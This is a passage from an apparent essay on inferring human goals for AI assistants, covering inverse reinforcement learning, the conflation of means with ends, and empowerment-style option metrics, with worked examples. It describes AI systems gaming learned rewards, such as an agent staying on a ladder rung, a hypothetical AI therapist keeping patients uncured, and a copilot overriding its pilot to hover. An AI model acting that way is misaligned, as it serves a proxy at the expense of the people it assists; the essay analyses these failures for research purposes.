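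Later work restates and extends the result. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour in a fixed environment cannot rule out shaping or any change to the rewards of situations that never arise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes conventions that economists and computer scientists use to pick out a single reward function. Adopting a convention makes the answer unique but does not guarantee that it is true. For example, fixing the value of leaving nursing at 8 gives reading A, while fixing it at 4 gives reading B.

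Economists need the true rewards to predict what people will do under new conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had changed so little that researchers could not tell directly from past behaviour what a cut would do. They had to estimate what drivers wanted and then simulate drivers' choices under other taxes.

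Cao and colleagues also show that an observer can usually recover the rewards, up to a constant added to all of them, if she sees choices made with the same rewards but a different discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment. Suppose a student with Nina's tastes is so impatient that a reward one step away is worth only 0.6 of its full value. On reading A, studying is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she takes the shop's offer of 7. On reading B, it is worth 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6, so she studies. The readings predict different choices because impatience reduces the value of the later job but not of the immediate enjoyment of studying.

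A further result applies to rewards that depend only on a person's state, as Nina's do. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if a person could go to either of them from the same state, or if a chain of such links joins them. When each action has a definite outcome, an observer can recover the rewards, again up to a constant, only if all the states are linked. Nina first chooses between studying and the shop, and later between the job and leaving, but nothing links the two pairs. The offer of a job without study links them, because she can then compare the job with the shop directly.

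Some new situations are more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features in different places. Even unlimited feedback in one rules out fewer possible rewards than feedback in the other. Cao and colleagues warn that, for some pairs of environments, small errors in estimating how often people make each choice become large errors in the inferred rewards.

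The assumption that rewards stay the same is the hardest one to satisfy with dual goals. Ruth would enjoy her class less if the interpreting job disappeared, so an observer who removed the job to see what she would do would undervalue the class as an end, as happens with the removal test.

One could repair the model by treating a class with the prospect of a job and a class without it as different states. But then the observer can't directly infer her reward in one state from her behaviour in the other. Nina's case has a similar weakness. If she could not nurse properly without studying, the job offered at the start would be a different and probably worse job, so her refusal would not show that she enjoys studying.

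### Vegetables and ice cream

Many methods for learning rewards avoid these difficulties by making a strong assumption. Cao and colleagues point out that these methods tacitly treat the person as myopic, choosing only for immediate rewards. If Nina chose nursing over the shop, such a method would infer that she likes studying more than working in a shop.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study the harm that can result from mistaking means for ends. In their opening example, an assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream. Alice might also like vegetables fairly well and want the health benefits. Then both kinds of help would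 be of some use, and how much of each she would welcome depends on how much she values the taste and the health benefits.

They define conflation as mixing a state's value into its reward. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if

cr̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some β above 0 and no higher than 1. Here r is the true reward, and β is the degree of conflation. At 0.1, the learned reward is nine parts true reward and one part state value. The constants c (which must be positive) and k allow for a different scale and starting point, which don't affect what a person prefers. In their model a person wants the highest average reward over an unlimited time, so V* adds up how far her present and later rewards exceed that average.

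### A slight mistake with the worst result

The main example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an attempt to move to the instrumental goal succeeds only with a small probability ε. At the instrumental goal the reward is −1, and the agent can either stay or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward, M. The agent cannot stay at the terminal goal and goes straight back to the common state.

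With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a round trip takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state. The agent earns 20 − 1 = 19 per trip, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best it can do. The worst it can do is go to the instrumental goal and stay there, earning −1 at every step.

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any degree of conflation above zero, there are values of M and ε that produce the worst outcome, in which an agent that maximizes the learned reward stays at the instrumental goal forever. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high state value, because the terminal goal is one step away. Conflation therefore raises the instrumental goal's learned reward, and the agent can collect that reward at every step, whereas it can collect the terminal goal's reward only once per trip.

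With 20% conflation and the numbers above, the learned reward is about 2.6 at the instrumental goal if we set it at 0 in the common state. A round trip now averages only about 1.3 per step on the same scale, so the agent prefers to stay at the instrumental goal. Formulas in the extended version by Marklund and colleagues imply that this preference starts at about 13% conflation. With M = 200 and ε = 1/300, less than 1% is enough. So how much conflation counts as "slight" depends on how large and how rare the final reward is.

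A second theorem explains how a method could make this mistake. In a common approach, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the program treats each choice as a preference for the clip with more reward in it. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. If each pair shows two single steps from the same state, the comparisons connect all the states, and there is unlimited data, the program learns the state values exactly, apart from a constant. In Nina's case, it would score studying 3 points above the shop on either reading, although the true reward of studying is 7 points below the shop's on reading A and 3 points below on reading B.

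In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, an agent trained on these scores stays at the instrumental goal whenever M exceeds about 1.08. Longer clips produce a mix of reward and state value instead of state value alone.

Some confusions about people's comparisons do less damage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers people who judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. Marklund and colleagues note that if a program learns those shortfalls exactly and treats them as rewards, the best policies stay the same. In tests, however, programs that learned the shortfalls only approximately performed poorly. The shortfalls would not distinguish the two readings of Nina either, because studying falls short by 0 on both.

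### Stuck on the ladder

The theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their exact definition is probably too strict for real settings. But they describe a real case from a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained programs to play Atari games using rewards learned partly from people's judgements. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the program moved up the ladder, and the trained program stayed on the top rung instead of continuing to the key.

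A hypothetical case is closer to what an assistant might do. Therapists treat obsessive handwashing by asking patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer periods. An AI therapist that learned from professionals' sessions might assign reward to short periods of resistance as ends in themselves. A cured patient stops coming, so the program could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise than by curing anyone.

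Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make this kind of failure likely:

1. Some states have high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
2. Other states have high state value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The ladder fits both conditions. Completing the level ends the game, and the program can stay on the top rung indefinitely without scoring.

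### When the means is enjoyable

In Marklund and colleagues' example, the instrumental goal is unpleasant, with a reward of −1. Dual goals such as Ruth's class are enjoyable, so they may not meet the second condition. If they don't, mistaking them for pure ends should do less harm. This is an inference from the example, which Marklund and colleagues don't prove, but it is easy to check with their formulas. The table keeps ε at 1/15 and changes the rewards.

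| Reward at the instrumental goal | Reward at the terminal goal | Best average per step | Loss per step from staying at the instrumental goal | Conflation needed to make the agent stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20 | 1.12 | 2.12 | 13% |
| 1 | 20 | 1.24 | 0.24 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 200 | 11.82 | 10.82 | 6.5% |

When the instrumental goal has a reward of 1 and the terminal goal a reward of 20, the agent loses about a ninth as much by staying at the instrumental goal as it does in the original example. Staying there is also no longer the worst outcome, which is now to remain in the common state and earn nothing. But it takes much less conflation to make the agent stay. An enjoyable means is therefore easier to mistake for the terminal goal, though the agent loses less by making that mistake.

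The last row shows why this holds only for some dual goals. The instrumental goal is as enjoyable as before, but its reward is now far below the average the agent could have had, so the second condition holds again and the agent loses a lot by staying. An assistant that kept enrolling Ruth in pleasant Spanish classes would do little harm if the interpreting job were only slightly better than her present one, but it could do her great harm if the job would transform her life. The example also assumes that the reward stays the same however long the agent remains, whereas Ruth's enjoyment might fade by the fifth beginners' course.

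### Asking people

Nina has never faced the right choice, but an assistant could describe it and ask what she would do. It might ask whether she would rather study and then work at the hospital, or have the same job without studying. The job is the same either way, so her answer depends on how she feels about studying.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a general method that uses such comparisons. They score each stretch of behaviour by the rewards within it plus the value the person places on the state where it ends. A program that fits both parts to people's answers can separate what they want from what they expect to happen. For example, someone watching a robot look for treasure may want it to step left because she wrongly thinks the left edge of the grid connects to the right. A program that assumed her beliefs were correct would infer that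 she likes the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's method would attribute her preference to what she expects to follow and still learn that she wants the treasure.

They prove that under two assumptions, the recovered rewards express the person's preferences about the long run, even when her beliefs are wrong. The first is that a reward function can express those preferences at all. The second is that her judgements of short stretches are all consistent with a single picture of how the future will go. People may not be that consistent, especially if they imagine a different future for each question.

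People also can't compare whole futures directly. Marklund and Van Roy note that an endless sequence of events contains too much for anyone to take in, so they use shorter stretches. Nina can compare two three-year courses, but her answer will include a guess about what comes after them, and the program has to separate that guess from how much she likes the courses themselves.

People may also rate something other than what a program is meant to measure. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Mark Ho and colleagues, who found that people giving feedback often rate how good an action is compared with the best one available, not how rewarding it is at that moment. If an assistant asked Nina to rate an hour of anatomy revision, she might give it full marks because revising was the sensible thing to do, even if she was bored throughout. Asking how much she enjoyed the hour would be better,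 but would still miss anything else she valued about it.

Questions about situations a person has never been in have a further weakness, because her answers are predictions. Nina has not yet spent a day on a ward or a week studying anatomy, so she may not know whether she would miss the study if she could skip it. She would give a better answer after a term, though by then studying may have changed what she likes.

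## What a measure of options can and cannot say about a goal

An observer who watches Nina choose can at least learn how much better one path is for her than another. An option metric needs only a description of what leads to what, so an assistant could calculate Nina's score without knowing anything about her tastes. This makes such metrics attractive, since tastes are hard to learn, but it also limits what they can show about her goals.

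### Empowerment in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give their definition, which in slightly simpler notation is

E(s) = max I(A; S' | s)

Here s is a person's present state, A is the sequence of actions she takes over a fixed number of steps, and S' is the state she is in at the end. I stands for mutual information, which is how much someone would learn about where she ended up by finding out what she did. It is the difference between two uncertainties:

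I(A; S' | s) = H(S' | s) − H(S' | A, s)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a draw from eight equally likely cards has three. The first H is the uncertainty about her final state before anyone knows her actions, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they are known.

The result depends on how often she takes each sequence of actions. "Max" means that we use the frequencies that make the information largest, whether or not she would act that way. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call these frequencies a device for scoring the state and point out that no goal appears in the formula.

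If every action has a certain outcome, the second H is zero, because her actions settle where she ends up. The first H is largest when all the states she can reach are equally likely. As *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, explains, her empowerment is then just the logarithm of the number of reachable states:

E(s) = log2 (number of reachable states)

Empowerment is lower when chance decides part of the outcome. Suppose Ruth can reach eight states, but two of them are hospital posts, and the hospital assigns her to one by coin toss whichever she applies for. She could still end up in any of the eight states, but she has only seven distinct choices, so her empowerment is log2 7, or about 2.81 bits, instead of 3.

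### A course, a drill programme and a concert

Ruth has a free evening each week. She could go to concerts, take a Spanish course she enjoys, or do dreary Spanish grammar drills on a screen. Without Spanish, she could be in any of four jobs next year, including her present one, and going to concerts would not change that. The course would add four jobs that require Spanish, including hospital interpreter, for a total of eight. The drills would lead to the same eight jobs and a ninth, translating invoices.

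Her colleague Omar has the same three choices and would have the same jobs open to him afterwards. But he hates group lessons and finds drills soothing.

| Activity | Later outcomes | Empowerment afterwards | Reward of the activity to Ruth | Reward of the activity to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill programme | 9 | 3.17 bits | −3 | 3 |
| Spanish course | 8 | 3 bits | 4 | −5 |
| Concerts | 4 | 2 bits | 5 | 0 |

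Empowerment is highest for the drills, second highest for the course and lowest for the concerts for both of them. Suppose both value the interpreting post most, at 20, and the best of the four jobs without Spanish at 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the state value of the course to Ruth is 4 + 18 = 22. The drills are worth −3 + 18 = 15 and the concerts 5 + 9 = 14. If an assistant sent her to the drills instead of the course, she would lose 7 points for the sake of a job she doesn't want.

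The same advice would suit Omar, for whom the drills are worth 21 and the course only 13. But the assistant would be right about him by luck, since it would have given him the same advice if he had shared Ruth's tastes.

### Why tastes make no difference

Other examples would give the same result, because of what goes into the calculation.

1. To work out a person's empowerment, one needs the possible states, the possible actions, and the probability that each action leads to each state.
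2. Two people can have all of these in common and enjoy different things.
3. So they can have the same empowerment while enjoying different things.

The argument applies to any measure calculated only from what leads to what, whether or not it uses logarithms. Examples include a plain count of outcomes and the spread of final states that Du and colleagues used as a stand-in for empowerment. Such a measure reflects what a dual goal leads to, but not the value of doing or having it in itself.

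Including a person's mood in the description of each state, on the grounds that enjoyment is part of the world, would not distinguish Ruth from Omar. The course would take Ruth to eight states in which she is cheerful and Omar to eight in which he is miserable, so both counts would still be eight. Including moods can even make the measure worse. If an evening is sure to leave Ruth happy, her mood adds nothing to her empowerment, but if she could make the evening either delightful or wretched, her mood adds one bit.

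Mutual information depends on whether outcomes differ, not on which of them is better. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a problem engineers met when designing assistive interfaces. Randomly swapping the functions of the keys does not change the information between a user's commands and what happens next, but the user would find the device maddening.

A better objection is that enjoyment can affect a person's options. If Omar is bored, he may learn less Spanish and have fewer jobs to choose from. His boredom would then lower the score, but only by reducing his job options. An assistant that cheered him up for this reason would be treating his enjoyment as a means.

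Some formal work therefore keeps separate terms for reward and for options. The 2022 thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* considers an agent that acts for a while before anyone settles its reward. Under certain conditions, its best policy trades off the average reward it expects to collect in the meantime against its power, a measure of how well it could do later across many possible rewards. If every state gave it the same power, only the average reward would matter. Such a scheme can count both the enjoyment of a class and the options that follow it, but somebody has to specify the rewards.

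### Options that lead to nothing anyone wants

Even as a measure of instrumental value, empowerment counts outcomes without accounting for how much each one matters. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that it can rank a useless set of options above a useful one. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can either let her reach the goals or block them all and give her a board of seven switches.

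With the board, she can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each of the three steps. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. If the robot helps her reach her goals, she can reach any one of the four at any one of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. So a robot that maximizes this version of empowerment, which counts histories and not just final states, gives her the board, and she then has no chance of reaching any of her goals.

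The example assumes she has no interest in switches. If she were a child who loved flipping them, the board might be the better choice, but empowerment would be 9 bits either way.

Ruth's drill programme is a milder case of this. Its ninth job raises her empowerment from 3 to 3.17 bits whether or not she wants the job. A thing's instrumental value depends on how good its results are, and the number of results is at best a rough guide to that.

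### Effective empowerment and the average person

Empowerment, as Klyubin and his colleagues defined it, concerns what a person could do. Ji and colleagues call this potential empowerment and contrast it with effective empowerment, which concerns what the person's actual behaviour achieves. In their example, a hiker maximizes potential empowerment by climbing to the peak of a mountain, where every trail is open, and staying there. To maximize effective empowerment from the peak, the hiker would take different trails down on different occasions.

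Effective empowerment rewards using options only when they are used in varied ways, so it may not satisfy critics who worry about an assistant that accumulates options and never uses them. If Ruth goes to her class every Tuesday without fail, the mutual information between that decision and her future is zero, because her decision is never in doubt. If she skipped one week in ten at random, it could reach 0.47 bits, and if she tossed a coin each week, 1 bit. More generally, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people who pursue a goal rationally tend to leave little to chance, whereas maximizing this kind of information requires randomness.

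The measure depends on behaviour as well as on what leads to what, so it could differ between Ruth and Omar if they behaved differently. But Nina's effective empowerment is the same on both readings of her goals, because she makes the same choices on both.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* nevertheless derives its guarantee of a minimum average reward from effective empowerment:

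√E ≤ (β/e) × J

In this formula, E is the person's effective empowerment, added up over time with later amounts discounted. J is her expected reward, averaged over all the reward functions she might have. β measures how reliably she picks her better options, and e is about 2.718. An assistant that raises E therefore raises the lower bound on J.

The proof assumes a long horizon and a world in which the distant future does not depend on the starting point. Her action today then has no lasting direct effect. It can still carry information about the future, but only because both reflect what she wants. So her actions cannot carry more information about the future than they carry about her reward function.

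The second step limits that information by how much her choices matter to her. If someone would get almost the same reward whatever she did, she would choose nearly at random, and her choices would reveal little about her. If her choices reveal a lot, she must be getting more reward from them than she would from choosing at random.

This links options to reward, but the assumptions exclude much of Ruth's life. Some of her choices are final, such as letting the enrolment deadline for a course pass. The guarantee is also weaker for people who choose well (those with a higher β), though they presumably do better than people who choose carelessly.

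The most important assumption is that the possible rewards are spread evenly over the states. An average over such rewards can hide a bad result for a particular person. Suppose ten people each want to enter a different one of ten rooms. An assistant that opens the first nine rooms gives them an average reward of 0.9, and one that opens only the tenth gives them 0.1. If Ruth's class meets in the tenth room, she can't get in with the first assistant, even though its average is much higher.

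People's ends are not spread evenly. Most parents want healthy children more than a particular arrangement of the furniture. The paper says the argument could work for other distributions, but would generally need a correction in favour of states that people are more likely to value. Making that correction would require knowledge of people's ends. The paper also warns that a couple who have a child can choose among far fewer holidays, and that nobody wants an assistant to obstruct them for that reason.

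### A lower bound is not a ranking

Ji and colleagues prove a similar result for a person who learns several ways of acting before she finds out which states are rewarding. They draw a reward for each state at random, without favouring any state, and assume she uses the best way of acting she has learned. Her average reward is then at least about half the mutual information between her way of acting and the state she ends up in, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

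They stress that this is only a lower bound. In their example, a person at one starting point can go to either of two places and nearly always gets where she means to go. At another, she can aim for any of three places but sometimes lands in the wrong one. The first starting point has more empowerment, but she would do better on average from the second. A metric can therefore rank two starting points wrongly even as means, and even when all outcomes are equally likely to be worth having.

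Ji and colleagues prove that if the rewards favour some states, a person's empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the benefit of being able to adapt is close to zero. Empowerment can also be high with little benefit when states vary continuously. If Ruth could put her coffee cup down in any of a million distinguishable positions within one square centimetre, she would have about 20 bits of control over it, but her coffee would be equally pleasant in every position.

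### Counting goals instead of states

A metric could avoid the switchboard problem by counting only outcomes that somebody might want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose one that starts from a list of goals a person might have. They define a goal as a proposition about the world, or equivalently as the set of states in which the proposition is true. A person's capability to attain goal g from state s is

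C(s, g) = 1, if s is one of the states in g

C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s', g) over the possible next states, otherwise

If everything has come to an end and the goal is still unmet, C is zero. The average assumes that the person is pursuing g, and it uses a model of how she would really behave, mistakes included. Capability is thus the chance that she would attain the goal if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her individual power combines her capabilities for all the goals on the list:

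Power(s) = log2 Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If she is sure to attain whichever of eight goals she picks, her power is log2 8, or 3 bits, the same as her empowerment. Goals she might fail to attain count for less. With ζ = 2, four goals that she has an even chance of attaining add up to 4 × 0.5² = 1, so her power is log2 1, or zero.

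This is a better account of usefulness. The switchboard scores badly as long as no arrangement of switches is on the list of goals. The metric also allows for people who find many options confusing. In one model of imperfect choice that Heitzig and Potham analyse, a moderately careless person's power peaks at about six options and falls if more are added.

It can even reverse the ranking of Ruth's drills and course. Suppose the drills bore her so much that she has only a 70% chance of finishing them, and that each of the nine jobs counts as a goal. Ignoring delay, the four jobs without Spanish contribute 1 each and the five with Spanish contribute 0.7² = 0.49 each. The total is 6.45, so her power when she enrolls is about 2.69 bits, compared with 3 for a course that she is sure to finish. Here her enjoyment affects the score, but only because it helps her finish. If she were equally bored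 but determined enough to be sure of finishing, the drills would rank first again.

Heitzig and Potham deliberately leave out final value. Under one of their axioms, neutrality, a person's power depends only on how many goals she can attain and how reliably, not on which goals they are. Suppose Ruth is certain to get a job in the records office if she wants it and has an even chance of getting the interpreting post, which she would much prefer. Swapping those chances would delight her, but her power would stay the same. Heitzig and Potham adopt the axiom because people's goals change and are hard to learn from their choices, so they want to find out how much an assistant can do without knowing those goals.

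Neutrality also makes the measure depend heavily on how the list divides up goals. Heitzig and Potham concede that some goals may come in many more variations than others. If the list has separate entries for interpreting on weekdays, at weekends and at night, but only one for going to concerts, three times as many entries count in favour of the Spanish course, even though nobody has decided that interpreting matters three times as much.

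### Goals that last a while

A set of states suits a goal that a person reaches, such as having a certificate, better than an activity that she values while it lasts. If we define Ruth's enjoyment of the class as the set of states in which she is sitting there enjoying herself, her capability becomes 1 as soon as she is in one of those states, and nothing that happens afterward affects it. A single pleasant minute would attain the goal as fully as a year of Tuesday classes. In the reward model, by contrast, she receives a reward at every step, so a second good term adds value beyond the first.

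*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an earlier version of the metric, whose definition of a goal fits such activities even less well. It requires that a person who has reached one state in a goal cannot go on to reach another. "Enjoying a Spanish class" breaks that rule, because a student who enjoys the class one Tuesday can enjoy it again the next. The goal would have to be something like enjoying the class on a particular date.

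Heitzig and Potham's assistant adds up a person's power over time, so every moment counts, whether in the class or outside it. They require the list of goals to be broad enough that each state is in at least one goal. Sitting in the class therefore attains a goal, but so does sitting in the corridor, and by neutrality the two count equally.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a goal as a set of histories instead of a set of states. Their examples include eating an apple after finishing the coffee, and never entering a certain room. Such goals become sets of states again if each state includes a record of how the person got there. One can then say when a history is sure to satisfy a goal. The first goal is sure to be satisfied as soon as the person eats the apple after the coffee, but the second is sure to be satisfied only when the period under consideration ends.

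With histories, "enjoy at least ten of this term's twelve classes" is a valid goal. This repairs the definition by letting a goal include how long an activity lasts and the order in which things happen. But the goal is still all or nothing, so enjoying nine classes counts as a failure. One could add goals for enjoying at least one class, at least two, and so on up to twelve. Ruth would then attain another goal with each class she enjoyed, so the count would rise with her enjoyment.

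But whoever wrote that list would have decided that Ruth's enjoyment was worth twelve entries. An even-handed list would also include goals for being bored in at least one class, at least two, and so on, and somebody who enjoyed the term would then score no higher than somebody who hated it. Making every possible history a goal would not help either. Ruth can attend or skip each of twelve classes, which gives 4,096 patterns of attendance, or 12 bits. A single concert gives two patterns, or 1 bit. The course would score higher because it has more classes to attend or skip.

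Dual goals are also difficult to represent in the model used by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, because it gives a person only one goal at a time. The researchers leave mixtures of goals in varying amounts for later work. One could write "enjoy the class and get the certificate" as a single goal, but this would not record that the enjoyment is worth 4 to Ruth and the job prospect 18.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could gradually learn which goals a person probably has and give them more weight in the sum. The score could then differ between Ruth and Omar, since "enjoy the class" would have a high weight for her and a low one for him. But the assistant would set these weights by inferring what each person wants from their choices, with all the problems that involves. A high weight on "become an interpreter" also wouldn't show whether Ruth wants the work for itself or for the pay.

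### How much a goal adds

An option metric is still useful for measuring how much a goal adds to what a person can do later. If Ruth does nothing with her free evening, she has four possible jobs, or 2 bits. Subtracting those 2 bits from each activity's total gives that activity's contribution. The table includes one more way to spend the evening.

| Activity | Bits it adds | Does Ruth value it for itself? |
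|---|---|---|
| Drill programme | 1.17 | No |
| Spanish course | 1 | Yes |
| Concert | 0 | Yes |
| Waiting two hours for a bus that never comes | 0 | No |

The bits distinguish the first two activities from the last two, but not a dual goal from a mere means, or a concert from a wasted evening. An assistant that used only this column would therefore have no reason to prefer the concert to the bus stop.

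A zero also doesn't show that an activity is useless. If Ruth had a bad back, physiotherapy might open no new jobs to her but let her do her present one without pain. Some useful goals reduce a person's options. When Ruth accepts the interpreting post, she gives up the other seven jobs open to her after the course, so her count for next year falls from eight to one. The post is still a dual goal, and it will pay her wages.

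Over ten years, those wages might open up more possibilities than the post closed off, so the number of bits a goal adds depends on how far ahead one looks. Ji and colleagues found this effect in a small grid world of two rooms joined by a door. The doorway and the centre of each room were all good places to be when later states counted for little, but the doorway was best when they counted for more. Someone has to decide whether to look one year ahead or ten before an assistant can work out how much a job adds to Ruth's options.

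## Whether an assistant needs to sort goals at all

An option metric gives one of Ruth's concerts the same score as a wasted evening at the bus stop, so an assistant needs something besides the metric. Defenders of option-based assistance have variously proposed giving the assistant a model of people's short-term wants, letting it guess their goals, leaving the choice to the person, and building an AI that treats every goal as a means. None of these proposals includes a list of means and ends, but some reintroduce one in another form.

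### Options for the long run and wants for the short run

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that a safe AI does not have to learn people's values in detail. Health, knowledge, money and influence help with nearly any long-term plan, so an AI can serve people by giving them more of these. Cannell states the idea as a limit. If P(s) is how much power a person has in state s, and r(s) is the state's reward, then for a wide class of rewards:

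the best plan for Σ γ^t P(s_t) approaches the best plan for Σ γ^t r(s_t) as γ approaches 1

Here t counts the steps from now. Roughly, a person who is patient enough should begin by gaining power, whatever she wants.

Power can't stand in for reward over a whole plan, because a woman who gained power at every step and never used it would get no reward. Steven Byrnes makes a similar complaint in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). Cannell replies that power at one date stands in for reward at a sufficiently later date. For example, an AI might maximize people's power in 2048 regardless of how they use it in 2049. Byrnes accepts that such an AI would have no reason to stop them from using it.

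A handover date works better for managing Ruth's savings than for planning her Tuesdays. If an assistant had to maximize the options she would have on 1 June and then leave her alone, it would give her grammar drills all winter, because they open up one more job than the Spanish course does. She could do as she liked from June, but she would have spent the winter on something she dislikes instead of a class she enjoys.

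Cannell admits that people sometimes want to spend what they have. Faced with a $100 meal, he says, an agent working purely for someone's empowerment "would always choose long term empowerment over any short term gain". This is why his essay's title includes "(almost)". He suggests two repairs: tuning the agent's discount rate to match the person's, or learning the person's short-term wants directly and using empowerment only for the long term, where he thinks values are much harder to model.

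The first repair, discounting, doesn't solve the problem with the meal. Discounting changes how much options count at different dates, so it can make an assistant prefer two options this year to eight in ten years, but the meal offers no new options at any date. Discounting doesn't help with Ruth's free evening either. The drills give her the most options next year, and they still rank first when we multiply every activity's total by the same discount.

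The second repair does better because an assistant would not have to decide which kind of goal the class is. It could enter Ruth's enjoyment of the class as a short-term want and the jobs as long-term options, then add the two. But a date separates the two parts, and people go on valuing things for their own sake after any date one picks. If the short term lasts a year, Dana's company next Thursday counts as something Ruth wants, while her company ten years from now counts only for the options it gives Ruth, which a better-connected friend could supply just as well.

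Stephen Zhao, who commented on the essay, doubts that any cut-off will work. A cut-off that comes too soon makes the AI short-sighted, one that comes too late means the AI never lets people spend their money, and any fixed period gives odd results for events close to the boundary. An experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, which Cannell cites to support his view, illustrates the first problem. A simulated assistant opened a door for its partner and kept out of the way while the partner walked down a tunnel to a reward. But when the assistant planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because a tunnel offers few options.

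Zhao also points out that people sometimes want to give up options, as when tourists go down in a submarine or protesters have themselves tied to a tree. Cannell answers that people who seem to be giving up power are usually exchanging it for another kind. The tourist gains knowledge and a good story, and someone who spends money on an evening with friends gains social influence. His example of a pure short-term reward is an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

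This again sorts goals into means and ends, which goes wrong when a goal is both. If Ruth takes Dana out to dinner, the dinner counts as mostly an investment under Cannell's answer. An assistant that believed this would suggest inviting the head of the interpreting department instead. Cannell's scheme can describe the dinner better by separating the pleasure of the evening from any later support, but the assistant then has to know roughly how large each part is.

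### Fun and friendship as stand-ins for power

Cannell thinks a drive for empowerment explains much of what people enjoy, including video games. In the comments on the essay, Byrnes objects that people want fun as an end in itself. Evolution may have given people a taste for fun because fun tended to make them more capable, but this does not show that they want it for that reason. An AI that valued only empowerment would therefore want different things for people than they want for themselves.

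Byrnes develops the objection with goals that are both means and ends. People value friendship and beauty for themselves, and both also tend to increase their power. A powerful AI that pursued power for people would presumably protect their friendships when these made them more powerful, but it would also look for cases where people would have more power without them. Byrnes imagines a system of automatic contracts that coordinates people better than trust does. The AI might install it and remove people's capacity for friendship, leaving them more powerful than before.

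A less dramatic version could happen to Ruth. If the assistant found a service that offered better support than Dana does, it could let the friendship lapse and count the change as an improvement. As long as friendship is the best way to get support, nobody would notice that the assistant doesn't value friendship for its own sake.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, compares people's goals to rivers that run into the same ocean. Steiner thinks an AI that cared only about a person's power would try to turn her into someone who wanted power, whatever she had wanted before. Cannell replies that the model of short-term wants would protect fun and friendship, and that the AI should also have a conservative idea of who it is meant to empower, so that it could not change people much.

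The assistant then relies mostly on its model of wants. Byrnes suspects that if the model were good enough, the empowerment part would be unnecessary, because an AI that aimed at human flourishing would give people options wherever options helped. Cannell defends the empowerment part on the grounds that errors in predicting people's values compound over time, whereas options remain useful whatever people come to want. This justifies caution about predicting which career Ruth will prefer at sixty, but it gives little reason to ignore Dana, because Ruth will probably still want Dana's company in ten years.

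Cannell also grants that mortality limits how far ahead people can sensibly plan, and he expects the argument to work better for beings who no longer die. His essay begins by asking what readers would like to become in a thousand or a million years. For someone with forty years left, much of what she values falls in the part of life that he leaves to the other model.

### Mixing options with a guess at the goal

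In the lunar-lander study, Du and colleagues gave their assistant both an end and a measure of options. They rewarded it for landing the craft at the right site, whose location it could not see, and added a bonus for making the craft controllable. Twenty people played 50 games with this assistant and 50 with one that had no bonus. On average they landed 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. Players' comments suggest that the extra steadiness reduced their sideways control somewhat.

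The size of the bonus mattered a great deal. In tests with simulated pilots, Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, since a hovering craft can still go in many directions and a landed one can't.

Zhao takes the hovering as evidence that empowerment is not safe to maximize. Cannell considers it a matter of settings, and adds that a pilot with limited fuel and years of missions ahead would have more options after a safe landing than after running out of fuel, but that the game is too short to show this. That may be true, but it makes landing valuable only for the missions that follow, so the copilot has no reason to land on the last mission, when the pilot just wants to get home.

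The same kind of mixture can handle Ruth's free evening. Suppose the assistant knows how much she enjoys each activity, and adds c points for each bit of empowerment.

| Activity | Enjoyment | Bits | Total score | Weights at which it comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts | 5 | 2 | 5 + 2c | c below 1 |
| Spanish course | 4 | 3 | 4 + 3c | c between 1 and about 41 |
| Drill programme | −3 | 3.17 | −3 + 3.17c | c above about 41 |

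The course is the best choice for Ruth, and the assistant picks it at a wide range of weights without classifying it as a means or an end. At weights above 41, the assistant behaves like the hovering copilot and sends her to the drills instead.

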